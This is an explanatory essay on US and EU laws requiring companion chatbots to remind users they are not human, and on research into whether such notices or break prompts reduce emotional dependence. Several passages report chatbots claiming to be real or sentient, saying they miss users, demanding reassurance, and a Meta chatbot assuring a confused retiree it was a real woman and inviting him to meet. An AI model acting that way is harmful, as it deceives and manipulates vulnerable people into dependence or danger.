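# Mandatory "I am an AI" reminders and emotional dependence on companion chatbots

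## What the reminder laws require and what they are meant to do

A companion chatbot is an AI system designed or used for a continuing, human-like social relationship, such as that of a friend, confidant or romantic partner. Companies market apps such as Replika and Character.AI this way, though people also form such relationships with general assistants like ChatGPT. Users can pick a ready-made personality or write their own, and some apps charge for more control over the companion's looks, voice or relationship status. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025), 72% of teenagers in a Common Sense Media survey had used an AI companion.

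Emotional dependence, or over-attachment, means relying on a chatbot for emotional needs so much that the user becomes distressed when separated from it or neglects the rest of their life. A case that recurs in the legislative record involves a 17-year-old in Texas with autism. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025), he grew strongly attached to a chatbot, withdrew from his family and lost about 20 pounds. When his parents tried to limit his use, the chatbot allegedly expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents. But in a Stanford study of young adults with companion chatbots, cited by the Future of Privacy Forum, 3% said the chatbot had temporarily stopped their suicidal thoughts.

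Several US states have responded to concerns about dependence by requiring chatbots to show short messages. An identity disclosure tells users that they are talking to an AI, not a human. A periodic reminder repeats that disclosure at a fixed interval, usually every three hours, while the conversation continues. A break reminder suggests that the user stop for a while. New York and California were the first states to require such messages in laws on companion chatbots, and the two laws differ a good deal.

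### New York: every user, every three hours

New York enacted Article 47 of the General Business Law with its May 2025 budget, and the law took effect on November 5, 2025. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, contains the full article. The law covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship. To qualify, a system must keep information from earlier sessions to personalize the exchange, ask unprompted emotional questions, and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. The law excludes customer service bots, internal business tools, and systems that their makers design and market primarily for efficiency, research or technical assistance. The maker of a general assistant therefore has some room to argue that the law does not cover the assistant, even if some users treat it as a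 friend.

Once a system qualifies, the requirements apply regardless of the user's age or what the user believes. The operator must give a clear and conspicuous notice at the start of an interaction and repeat it at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The opening notice is required only once a day. Someone who talks to a companion for seven hours without a break should therefore see a notice at the start, another by the third hour and a third by the sixth. Someone who opens the app six times in a day, for forty minutes each time, may see only one.

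The state attorney general enforces the article and can ask a court for an injunction and civil penalties of up to $15,000 per day. The money goes to a suicide prevention fund. The same penalty applies to violations of the article's other main duty, which is to make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service.

The official text of section 1702, in the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), requires only a statement, spoken or written, that "the user is not communicating with a human." Commentators often get the content of this notice wrong. For instance, the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* describes a notice that the AI is a computer program unable to feel human emotions, and PlainStamp's *New York AI Companion Models*, a page on a small compliance site,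 adds a minimum type size, but neither requirement is in the law.

The longer wording comes from a different bill, A6767, the New York State Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2025). That bill would have required bold capitals of at least 16 points and a sentence calling the companion "unable to feel human emotion." It would also have left enforcement to private lawsuits by people who were harmed. FastDemocracy's *A 6767* (2025), a bill tracker, shows that the Assembly passed it in March 2025 and that it died in the Senate in January 2026. The two texts are easy to confuse because both propose an Article 47 with a section 1702 called "Notifications." The difference matters because a user can accept that the companion is not human and still believe that it cares about them, and the enacted notice does not contradict that second belief.

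### California: a narrower law than the one its author proposed

California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as a system that can give adaptive, human-like responses, meet a user's "social needs," and sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* that a definition based on capabilities may include tutors and assistants for which companionship is secondary. Bots used only for customer service or business purposes are exempt, as are many video game characters and smart speakers.

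The operator must tell adult users that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would be "misled to believe" that they are dealing with a human, and it never has to repeat the message. An operator that labels its app an AI companion on the first screen may well not have to give adults any notice.

The law requires more when the operator knows that a user is a minor. The operator must disclose that the user is interacting with AI. By default, it must also give a notice at least every three hours of a continuing interaction, combining a periodic reminder with a reminder to take a break. The law does not define "continuing," and Gluck points out that it is unclear how long a pause must be to restart the three-hour count. A teenager who talks to a companion all evening but stops for dinner might never receive the notice.

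Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Industry groups particularly disliked this provision, complaining that a glitch in the three-hour timer could expose a company to liability. The complaint has some merit, though a plaintiff still has to show that the violation caused an injury, which may be difficult when the violation is a missing reminder.

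The bill was originally much broader. The version heard by the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2025 (*Companion chatbots*, 2025) would have required operators to show every user the notice at the start of every interaction and at least every three hours after that. Operators would also have had to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. Pediatricians who backed the bill said other digital products have long used such "variable rewards" to increase engagement. Both provisions remained in July, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave unsolicited messages like "I miss you" as an example of what the limit on rewards would cover.

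Neither survived intact. According to the California Legislature's floor analysis of the September amendments, *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), lawmakers confined the general notice to users who would be misled, dropped the three-hour reminder for everyone except known minors, and replaced outside audits with self-reporting. The enacted text also omits the limit on engagement rewards. The analysis places the adult notice "at the beginning" of an interaction, but the enacted text does not include that detail. The advocacy group Tech Oversight withdrew its support for the bill and called what remained "little more than value signaling." That seems harsh on the suicide-prevention duties, which stayed in, but it is a fairly accurate description of what adults get from the reminder provisions.

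### What the sponsors expect the message to do

The record contains two accounts of how a reminder might help, and lawmakers tend to blend them. In the first, the reminder corrects a user's belief, or half-belief, that they are talking to a person. In the second, it interrupts a long conversation and gives the user a chance to stop.

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York Assembly, made both claims in a single answer, quoted in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* (2025). He said that people anthropomorphize what they interact with, attributing human traits to it, so even though "you know it's an AI," you begin to react as if you were talking to a person. The reminder, he said, "interrupts that process" by which feelings and attachment develop. Bores thus accepts critics' usual point that most users already know what they are talking to. He claims that users stop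 keeping this fact in mind and that the message reminds them of it, which is a weaker version of the belief claim and harder to test.

Other New York officials emphasized one account or the other. Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State* (2025) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement described notifications meant to "interrupt" people who use the systems for sustained periods. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, whose bills contributed to the budget provision, saw the danger in vulnerable users turning to digital companionship instead of support from real people they can trust (Gonzalez, 2025, *Senator Kristen Gonzalez's Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget*).

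Since 2018, California has prohibited using undisclosed bots to mislead people in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A coalition led by the trade group TechNet asked why companion chatbots needed another disclosure rule, especially one covering general-purpose models that nobody mistakes for people. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that deception was only part of the problem and that the bill's focus was "the emotional entanglement that can lead to real-world harm." Two months later, the legislature amended the bill so that adults receive a notice only if they would otherwise be deceived. The enacted requirement for adults therefore addresses deception, which the committee had treated as secondary.

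People do sometimes mistake a chatbot for a person. The committee's analysis includes the case of a Belgian man who came to believe that a chatbot named Eliza was a real person, and who later took his own life. In the findings of *Regulating artificial intelligence companion chatbots* (2026), the Washington State Legislature reasoned similarly that chatbots may "blur the distinction between human and artificial interaction" for minors, and that emotional dependency may follow.

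The two accounts of how reminders work call for different designs. If reminders work by correcting a belief, the wording matters a great deal, and a permanent label on the screen should do about as well as a timed message. If they work by interrupting the conversation, the wording hardly matters, but the timing does, and so does whether the user has to stop and respond. The New York and California statutes do not specify whether the user must stop and respond. Both require a "clear and conspicuous" notification, and a line of text that scrolls past while the conversation continues could arguably satisfy them.

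### Other states, and Europe

Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require some form of identity disclosure, but they differ on who should see it and how often. The table sets out five of the laws, based on their texts, including the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) and the Hawaii Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

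| State | Notice to adults | Repeated for adults | Repeated for minors | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Always | Every 3 hours | Every 3 hours | Attorney general, up to $15,000 per day |
| California | If a reasonable person would be misled | No | Every 3 hours, with break suggestion | Private lawsuits, at least $1,000 per violation |
| Hawaii | If a reasonable person would take it for a human | No | Every hour, with break suggestion, or a permanent on-screen disclaimer | Unfair-practices law, no private lawsuits |
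| Oregon (2027) | If a reasonable person would take it for a human | No | Every 3 hours, with break suggestion | Private lawsuits, at least $1,000 per violation |
| Washington (2027) | Always | Every 3 hours | Every hour | Consumer protection law |

Washington's law comes closest to aiming only at correcting users' beliefs about what they are talking to. Its frequent reminders don't have to include a suggestion to take a break, and operators must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human or otherwise contradicting the notice that it is an AI. Hawaii lets operators choose between a permanent disclaimer, which keeps that notice visible without interrupting users, and an hourly message, which both reminds and interrupts them.

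For the remaining states, MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* lists Colorado, Georgia, Iowa and Rhode Island as requiring a reminder every three hours for all users, and Idaho and Nebraska as requiring it only for minors. It lists Connecticut, like Washington, as requiring a reminder every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. Iowa's entry is uncertain because the law firm ZwillGen leaves it out of its list of states that require repeated notices for everyone.

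The choice of interval looks fairly arbitrary. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *SB 1546* began with an hourly reminder for minors and ended with a three-hour one. The Hawaii Legislature's *Conference Committee Rep* (2026) did the reverse, replacing a three-hour rule with an hourly one for minors, and gave no reason for the number. The interval seems to matter, though. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, relying on a statistics website, put average use of Character.AI at around two hours a day. A user who spent those two hours in one sitting would see at least one reminder under an hourly rule but none under a three-hour rule.

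Three hours has nevertheless become something of a default. IAPP's *A view from DC as chatbots go mainstream new laws proliferate* describes a federal bill, approved by a House committee, that would require breaks after three hours of uninterrupted use. A 2026 New York bill goes beyond reminders and targets certain chatbot features for minors. It had passed both houses of the legislature when the law firm Fox Rothschild wrote about it.

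Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, applicable since August 2, 2026, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, at the latest at the first interaction. The requirement does not apply where this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person, given the circumstances. A service that openly sells an AI girlfriend has a decent argument that it is exempt. The article covers chatbots of all kinds and sets no interval for repeating the notice. In practice, it is close to California's rule for adults.

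### The compelled-speech objection

In the United States, a law that makes a company deliver a message also raises a constitutional question, because the First Amendment protects the right not to speak. California's Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its April 2025 analysis that courts review compelled speech much less strictly in commercial settings than elsewhere, and generally uphold a law that directly advances a substantial government interest. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the committee that the bill would not survive in court. The committee quoted passages from the foundation's letter that criticize the limit on engagement rewards, the suicide protocol and the warning that chatbots may not suit some minors, but none that mention the three-hour reminder.

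This is probably because the Supreme Court set a lenient test for plain factual disclosures in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Under that test, a state may require a business to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome. Federal appeals courts have since applied the test to disclosures with other aims, such as calorie counts on New York City menus and radiation notices in Berkeley phone shops. "You are not communicating with a human" fits the category very well. The wording of A6767 would have been harder to defend, because what an AI system can or cannot feel is disputed. The break reminder is also less legally secure than the bare disclosure, since "take a break" is advice rather than fact.

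The statutes place the duty on the operator rather than the character, so the notice can appear outside the story, for example in a banner. This is the natural reply to an objection operators could raise, that a role-play character is closer to fiction than to advertising and the state is inserting its own sentence into a story every three hours.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) could also make the reminder laws harder to defend. In that case the Supreme Court ruled against notices that California had imposed on pregnancy centers, and it found that the state had shown only a hypothetical harm to justify one of them. Courts readily accept preventing deception as a state interest, but a state that defends the reminder on that ground may struggle to find many deceived users. Emotional dependence is easier to document, but a state that cites it has to explain why telling people something they already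 know would reduce their dependence.

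## Whether being told it is not human weakens attachment

A reminder can work by correcting a belief only if the user at least partly believes they are talking to a person, the reminder changes that belief, and the change makes the user less attached. If any of these conditions fails, the reminder may still be worth having for the sake of honesty, but it won't do much about emotional dependence.

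### Most people already know

The best test of whether people learn anything new from an identity label comes from research on political persuasion. For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) recruited 1,500 UK adults in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply. Each participant rated a policy before and after a conversation of two to six turns with a chatbot that argued for it on behalf of a campaign.

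Every group used the same chatbot, and only the labels differed. A control group saw no label. A second group saw a card before the chat that marked the content as AI-generated, and a banner that stayed on screen throughout. A third group saw the same, except that the card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal that it was trying to persuade them.

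When researchers asked participants whom they had talked to, 98 to 99% in every group said an AI chatbot. Almost 30% of the control group remembered seeing a label, although they had not been shown one. Few participants had a false belief for the label to correct, and it changed very little. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale in the control group and by 13.1 points in the group that saw only the identity label.

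A finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that there is no effect, because a study that is too small can miss a real one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they decided to treat any effect smaller than 3.7 points in either direction as negligible, and they then tested whether the data ruled out anything larger. They estimated the label's effect at 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from about −2 to +2. This is well within their limit, so the label may have had an effect of a point or so, but an effect as large as five points is almost certainly ruled out.

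The same method ruled out effects larger than 5.2 points on a 100-point scale of warmth toward the chatbot, and larger than 0.4 points on a seven-point scale of perceived manipulation. Participants did notice the label, since 97.8% of those who were shown only the label recalled it afterwards.

The card that quoted the instructions had a much larger effect, cutting the shift in attitudes to 6.3 points, about half the shift in the other groups. Participants also rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative. They already knew that they were talking to an AI, but not that it had instructions to change their minds and hide that it was doing so. A few lines of text can evidently alter how people respond to a chatbot if the text contains information they didn't already have. For a companion app, the equivalent might be a statement that the company designed the character to keep the user talking,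 which New York's required notice does not include.

The experiment measured warmth toward an unfamiliar chatbot during a short political chat, which is not the same as attachment to a companion that remembers the user's birthday. It also can't show what a label does for someone who believes the chatbot is human, because almost no participants believed that. It does bear on the claim by Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member, that users know they are talking to an AI but stop keeping it in mind. The banner kept that fact in view for the whole conversation, and people felt no less warmly toward the chatbot. However, six turns may not be long enough for anyone to forget.

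### What happens when the belief does change

To study how learning that a partner is not human affects a bond, researchers need some people who believe their partner is human. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) created that belief by deception in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*. University students in Germany spent about 15 minutes exchanging answers to personal questions with a partner they couldn't see. The answers they received had been prepared beforehand, some by people and some by a language model. The researchers told some students that their partner was human and others that it was an AI, regardless of which had written the answers.

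Among the 334 students who discussed emotional topics, those who believed their partner was human rated their closeness at 4.17 on a nine-point scale, while those who believed it was an AI rated it at 3.72. The gap is small but statistically significant, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. The second group also wrote answers about 8% shorter, which the researchers took as a sign of lower motivation. Their sense of closeness still grew by about one point over the conversation, compared with 1.2 points for the first group.

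So the belief does matter, but this comparison is about as favorable to disclosure as one could design. It contrasts full belief that the partner is human with full belief that it is an AI, before any relationship exists. A notice changes far less for someone who has known for months that their companion is software. The researchers also excluded people with mental health problems, who are among the users lawmakers worry about most.

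### How people can know and still feel

The tendency to read understanding and emotion into a program's output is called the ELIZA effect, after a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s (unrelated to the chatbot in the Belgian case). ELIZA mostly turned the user's own statements back into questions. Weizenbaum recalled that after a few exchanges with it, his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. She had watched him work on the program for months, so she almost certainly knew that it was not a person.

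Later experiments suggested that such reactions are partly automatic. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues found that people are polite to computers, rating a machine's performance more kindly when they give the rating on that same machine. On this view, cues such as language and turn-taking trigger social habits even when people don't believe the machine is a person. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) similarly describes chatbot users who know that the system is programmed but still attribute intentions to it.

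Readers cry over Anna Karenina even though they know she never lived. Some philosophers think this grief is part of a game of make-believe, while others think that imagining a person vividly is enough to cause real emotion. On either account, a note at the end of each chapter saying that Anna is not real would probably not lessen the grief. The comparison is limited, though, because a companion chatbot, unlike a novel, replies to its users and can say it missed them.

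Attachment theory, which psychologists developed to explain bonds between people, also suggests that knowing a chatbot is not human need not weaken attachment to it. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), people under stress look for someone or something that seems reliable or protective, and the established markers of attachment, such as a lasting wish to stay close, all appear in the use of AI companions. A chatbot that answers kindly at three in the morning may well seem reliable even to someone who knows it is software, and some users regard its being software as an advantage.

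Some heavy users feel attached to a chatbot even though they doubt that it is alive or has feelings. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 15 Replika users and 15 ChatGPT users, who had all spent more than three hours a week with the chatbot for at least a month. A 52-year-old man described himself as married to his Replika and was expecting a virtual child with her. He also called this world "make-believe" and said he was not ready to believe that she truly had thoughts and emotions. A ChatGPT user doubted that the chatbot was alive but would still hesitate to delete the app, because it would feel like "killing it."

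Manoli and colleagues call this pattern "bounded personhood", in which users are deeply attached to the chatbot but do not grant it the full standing of a person. Most of their interviewees said that the exchanges felt real in the moment and that doubts came when they stopped to think. That gives Bores some support, since a reminder might prompt this kind of reflection. But these users had already reflected, often at length, and were still attached.

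The pattern did not hold for about half of the Replika users, who credited their companion with genuine humanlike qualities. They knew it was an AI, so a notice that it isn't human would not contradict their beliefs.

*Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 582 posts about mental health from a Reddit forum for Replika users, written between 2017 and 2021. The study found that dependence on Replika differed from ordinary overuse of technology because users felt that Replika had needs of its own and that they had to meet them. One user felt guilty about neglecting it and pictured it sitting by the phone, waiting. Another wrote both that "she's not real" and that the two of them really loved each other.

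Some of this came from Replika itself, which told users that it was lonely and missed them, called itself "real" and "alive," and answered "I might be" when users asked whether it was sentient. Several users mentioned forgetting that it was not human, so the lapse Bores describes does occur. The forum posts can't show how common it is, because the researchers selected them by searching for terms related to mental health, and people in distress may be more likely to post.

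Users still face pressure to look after their companions. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) said their companions often expressed needs, which made them feel responsible for the companions' emotional well-being. One companion constantly asked its user to reassure it of her love. A user who gives in to such requests probably has a false belief, or something close to one, about what the chatbot feels rather than whether it is human.

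Some users know they are talking to an AI and are sad about it, but knowing this doesn't give them anyone else to talk to. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) quotes a participant who was sharing personal difficulties with a chatbot and wrote, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI." The participant explained that it felt like there was no one else.

### Whether beliefs about the chatbot's mind matter

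If attachment depends on what users believe about the chatbot's mind, a notice denying that it has one might work better. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, came close to testing this in a small experiment. They recruited 46 people at places such as community fairs, shopping venues and a museum, and had each chat for 15 minutes with a Replika character called Jackie. Beforehand, half read that Jackie was engineered to simulate social functions "without any mind or emotion behind it." The other half read that Jackie thinks and has a warm personality based on a "deep mind and emotion."

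Participants then rated Jackie's potential as a companion on two scales. The group that had read about a mind gave higher ratings for connection, meaning a sense of being in sync and caring for each other. The groups did not differ significantly on whether the exchange could leave a person feeling inspired or fulfilled. Ratings were low overall, which isn't surprising, since only two of the 46 participants regularly used an AI companion.

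This result is weak evidence. The planned check on whether the descriptions had changed how people saw Jackie found no difference between the groups, and later checks pointed in the expected direction but were not statistically significant. Because no group received a neutral description, the gap could mean either that denying a mind makes a chatbot less appealing or that asserting one makes it more appealing, and only the first would support a notice. Both descriptions also went much further than any enacted reminder. The closest legal counterpart is the failed New York bill that would have called the companion "unable to feel human emotion."

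Banks and Li doubt that repeated reminders would achieve much, arguing that it is unclear what the message adds if people are already skeptical of AI companions. This argument may hold for passers-by at a museum, but it is less convincing for people who have talked to a Replika every day for two years.

In a longer trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) looked at what accompanies anthropomorphism. They assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships compared with the word games.

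Within the chatbot group, however, people who anthropomorphized Replika more reported that it had a larger effect on their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends. The correlation was 0.52, which is fairly strong for this kind of research. A proponent of reminders could argue that a message that lowers anthropomorphism should therefore reduce the chatbot's effect on people's social lives.

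That argument has several problems. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned the activity but not the degree of anthropomorphism, so they can't show that the correlation is causal. It also appeared, more weakly (0.33), among people who had played word games. Some participants apparently attributed states of mind even to a word puzzle, and some of the link may reflect a habit of giving high ratings. The effects people reported were also mostly good. The more they anthropomorphized Replika, the more they said it had helped their relationships. Anthropomorphism made no detectable difference on a separate scale of social health.

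The trial also suggests that anthropomorphism comes from a wish for connection. People who began with a stronger wish for company and support went on to see Replika as more humanlike, while people who were simply lonelier did not. If this wish drives the perception, a notice that doesn't reduce the wish may not change the perception for long. This too is a correlation, but it fits the interviews, in which users often described turning to a chatbot after a divorce or a move to a new city.

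### Users who really are confused

The case for disclosure is much stronger for people who don't know they are talking to a machine. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) describes Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man who had suffered a stroke years earlier and had recently become confused at times. In March 2025 he set out for New York to meet "Big sis Billie," a Meta chatbot on Facebook Messenger that he took for a real woman. He fell on the way to the train and died of his injuries.

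Wongbandue had repeatedly asked the chatbot, Billie, whether it was real. It assured him that it was, suggested meeting and gave him an address. His daughter said he probably wouldn't have believed that someone was waiting for him in New York if the chatbot hadn't told him it was real. His case illustrates the belief account, since he held a false belief, was trying to check it, and might have stayed home if the chatbot had answered truthfully.

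But text at the top of the chat did disclose that AI generated the messages, until Billie's first few replies pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" remained in small type under the character's name, next to a blue check mark that Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic. Meta's internal standards, which were more than 200 pages long, did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people.

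A periodic reminder probably would not have helped either. The whole exchange ran to about a thousand words, so he is unlikely ever to have chatted for three hours without a break. A notice at the start of each day's conversation would have been more likely to help, though the chatbot would still have contradicted it. Washington's rule on chatbots that claim to be human fits the case best.

The reasonable-person test for adult notices in California, Hawaii and Oregon fits his case badly because it can easily miss people with impaired judgment, who have the most to gain from being told they are talking to an AI. A company could argue that a reasonable person would notice the letters "AI" under the chatbot's name, although that argument would be weaker if the chatbot insisted it was real.

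Young children may also be unsure what a chatbot is, and the laws are generally stricter for minors. Even for them, "not human" may be the wrong message. A small child knows that the family dog isn't human and is still sure that it loves them. A child who thinks of a chatbot the same way could believe every reminder and stay just as attached.

It is less clear that confusion is the problem for teenagers. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide, and his mother sued Character.AI, blaming a chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character. A company spokesperson told Horwitz that it prominently informs users that its characters aren't real people. That statement doesn't establish what the app displayed while Setzer was using it, or whether he ever doubted that the character was artificial. If he saw such notices, they were not enough to protect him, but nobody can know what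 would have happened without them.

Attachment is common among Character.AI users who write about the app online. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) identified it in 4,432 posts, about a fifth of those examined, making it the most frequent emotional outcome. Some users described grief when a chatbot was deleted or became inaccessible. People who post about an app are probably more involved with it than most users. Without a comparison group that saw no disclaimers, the posts also can't show whether the disclaimers made attachment less common.

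## Whether interrupting long conversations reduces use

A reminder that tells users nothing new could still help by interrupting a long conversation. Some users might stop chatting, and others might briefly feel less immersed. But under the current laws, the reminder often won't appear.

### When the message appears

Suppose one person talks to a companion chatbot for 185 minutes without a pause, and another opens the same app eight times in a day for 40 minutes each time, or 320 minutes in total. The table shows which notices each would receive.

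| Pattern of use | Adult in New York | Adult in California | Known minor in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| 185 minutes without a pause | At the start and at 3 hours | None | AI disclosure, then a break reminder at 3 hours |
| Eight 40-minute sessions, if each is a new interaction | At the first session only | None | AI disclosure only |
| Eight 40-minute sessions, if the minutes add up | At the first session and 20 minutes into the fifth | None | AI disclosure, then a break reminder 20 minutes into the fifth session |

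The column for California adults assumes that a reasonable person would realize the companion is software.

The last two rows differ only in what counts as a "continuing" interaction, which neither New York nor California defined. Under a third reading, pauses would also count, so someone who opened the app every two hours from 8 a.m. to 10 p.m. would be due four reminders, at 11 a.m. and at 2, 5 and 8 p.m.

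Lawyers describe California's trigger in slightly different ways. ZwillGen writes of three hours of "continuous use," which suggests that a pause restarts the count. The Future of Privacy Forum writes of "sustained interactions," which is more open to interpretation. An operator that doesn't want to interrupt its users can plausibly argue that closing the app ends the interaction.

Even when the reminder appears, it may come too late to shorten the conversation much. Someone who chats for 185 minutes, for example, sees it with only five minutes left.

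Typical use falls well short of three hours. Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, put average use at 80 minutes a day, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*. California's legislative record gives a higher estimate of two hours. One role-player interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) had about five sessions a week of 30 to 60 minutes each.

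Averages can hide a small group of very heavy users, and the reminder is mainly meant for them. Another of Guo, He and Quan's interviewees had conversations that reached about 1,000 turns. But someone who can't go two hours without checking on a companion may be as dependent as someone who talks to it all night, and a rule about unbroken sessions applies only to the second person.

### Whether less time would mean less dependence

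Much of the concern about heavy use comes from *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025), a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. They also assigned each person to personal conversations, non-personal ones or a free choice of topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. The dependence scale ran from 1 to 5, and the analysis adjusted for each person's score at the start.

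The assigned voice and topic had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. The March 2025 version reported small differences after adjusting for time spent, but the revised abstract does not. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, including greater dependence, whichever group they were in.

The trial can't show whether cutting people's chat time would have made them less dependent, because they decided for themselves how long to chat. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have both talked to the chatbot more and come to depend on it more. Adjusting for the first questionnaire doesn't remove the influence of something that happened later. Dependence can also increase use, so the extra chat time may have been a result of dependence. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so there was no group without one to compare them with.

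Participants also spent little time chatting. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. A trend within that range is very weak evidence of what happens in the third hour of a conversation.

People who chat because researchers asked them to don't seem to form much of a habit. Four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's Replika trial ended, 22% of the chatbot group said they had continued their assigned activity, compared with 62% of those assigned word games. Ten minutes a day isn't much, but the result suggests that time spent chatting doesn't create dependence by itself and that people who choose to chat differ in some way.

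Taking chatbots away from some people at random is a better way to test whether less use helps. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 625 ChatGPT users agreed to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and software blocked more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group, which also saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the break ended.

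This is evidence that using AI less can improve someone's social life, although the effect was small. Other results are less encouraging for reminders. The groups did not differ significantly in problematic use at the follow-up. People who had spent more minutes a day with AI gained no more from stopping than lighter users did, although one would expect them to gain more if daily minutes were causing the harm. The trial also tested complete abstention, a much stronger intervention than a reminder that persuades someone to stop twenty minutes early, and most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks rather than companionship.

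### Whether a prompt makes people stop

Based on the MIT trial, OpenAI's safety researchers suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. The trial's heaviest users had the worst outcomes on average, and their conversations contained more emotional content. The case for a prompt holds even if long sessions are only a sign that someone is struggling, because a company can easily detect them and asking about a break takes little effort. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and OpenAI didn't pursue the idea until reports emerged of severe effects on some users.

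OpenAI introduced break reminders in August 2025. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (OpenAI, 2025) shows a pop-up with the text "is this a good time for a break?" Its two buttons read "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful," so neither plainly offers to end the conversation. The announcement does not give the session length that triggers the message or the share of users who stop.

No published trial appears to have tested a three-hour notice or a break prompt in a companion chatbot. Dataconomy's *Character AI is closing the door on under 18 users* (2025) reported a noticeable decline in use by minors after Character.AI introduced several safeguards, including notices of time spent. The other safeguards included filtered characters, limits on romantic dialogue and a tool for parents. Any of these could have caused the decline, so it doesn't show whether the notices reduced use.

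Character.AI then announced a two-hour daily limit for under-18s, which would shrink over the following weeks until open-ended chat ended for them in late November 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The company was responding at least partly to regulators, so the change doesn't prove that the notices had failed. But a daily cap also covers someone who has eight short sessions in a day, whom a rule about continuing conversations can miss.

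The closest comparison may be online gambling, where pop-up messages also interrupt long sessions. *Testing Normative and Self-Appraisal Feedback in an Online Slot-Machine Pop-Up* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) studied an online casino that showed players a message after 1,000 slot games in a row. After a plain message, 0.67% of players stopped. After a fuller one, which also told them that few people play so many games, 1.39% did, so nearly 99% still carried on. These figures may not transfer to chatbot users, who aren't trying to win back losses as gamblers may be. But the laws create a similar situation, in which people deep into a long session see a message they can dismiss.

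A phone app called one sec had much larger effects. It makes users wait briefly when they open a distracting app, then asks whether they still want to continue. In *Directing Smartphone Use through the Self-Nudge App one sec* (2023), Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen followed 280 users for six weeks. Users backed out 36% of the time, and in the last week they tried to open the apps 37% less often than in the first. In a follow-up experiment, the option to back out had the largest effect, while a message encouraging reflection did not measurably help.

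These users had chosen to install the app, so they presumably wanted to cut down, and many companion users don't. The interruption also came before they had started. If the timing explains part of the difference from the gambling results, a pause when someone opens the companion app would work better than a notice three hours later, and it would also reach people who open the app many times a day. If the option to leave matters more than the message, the pop-up needs a button that closes the chat, which neither New York nor California requires.

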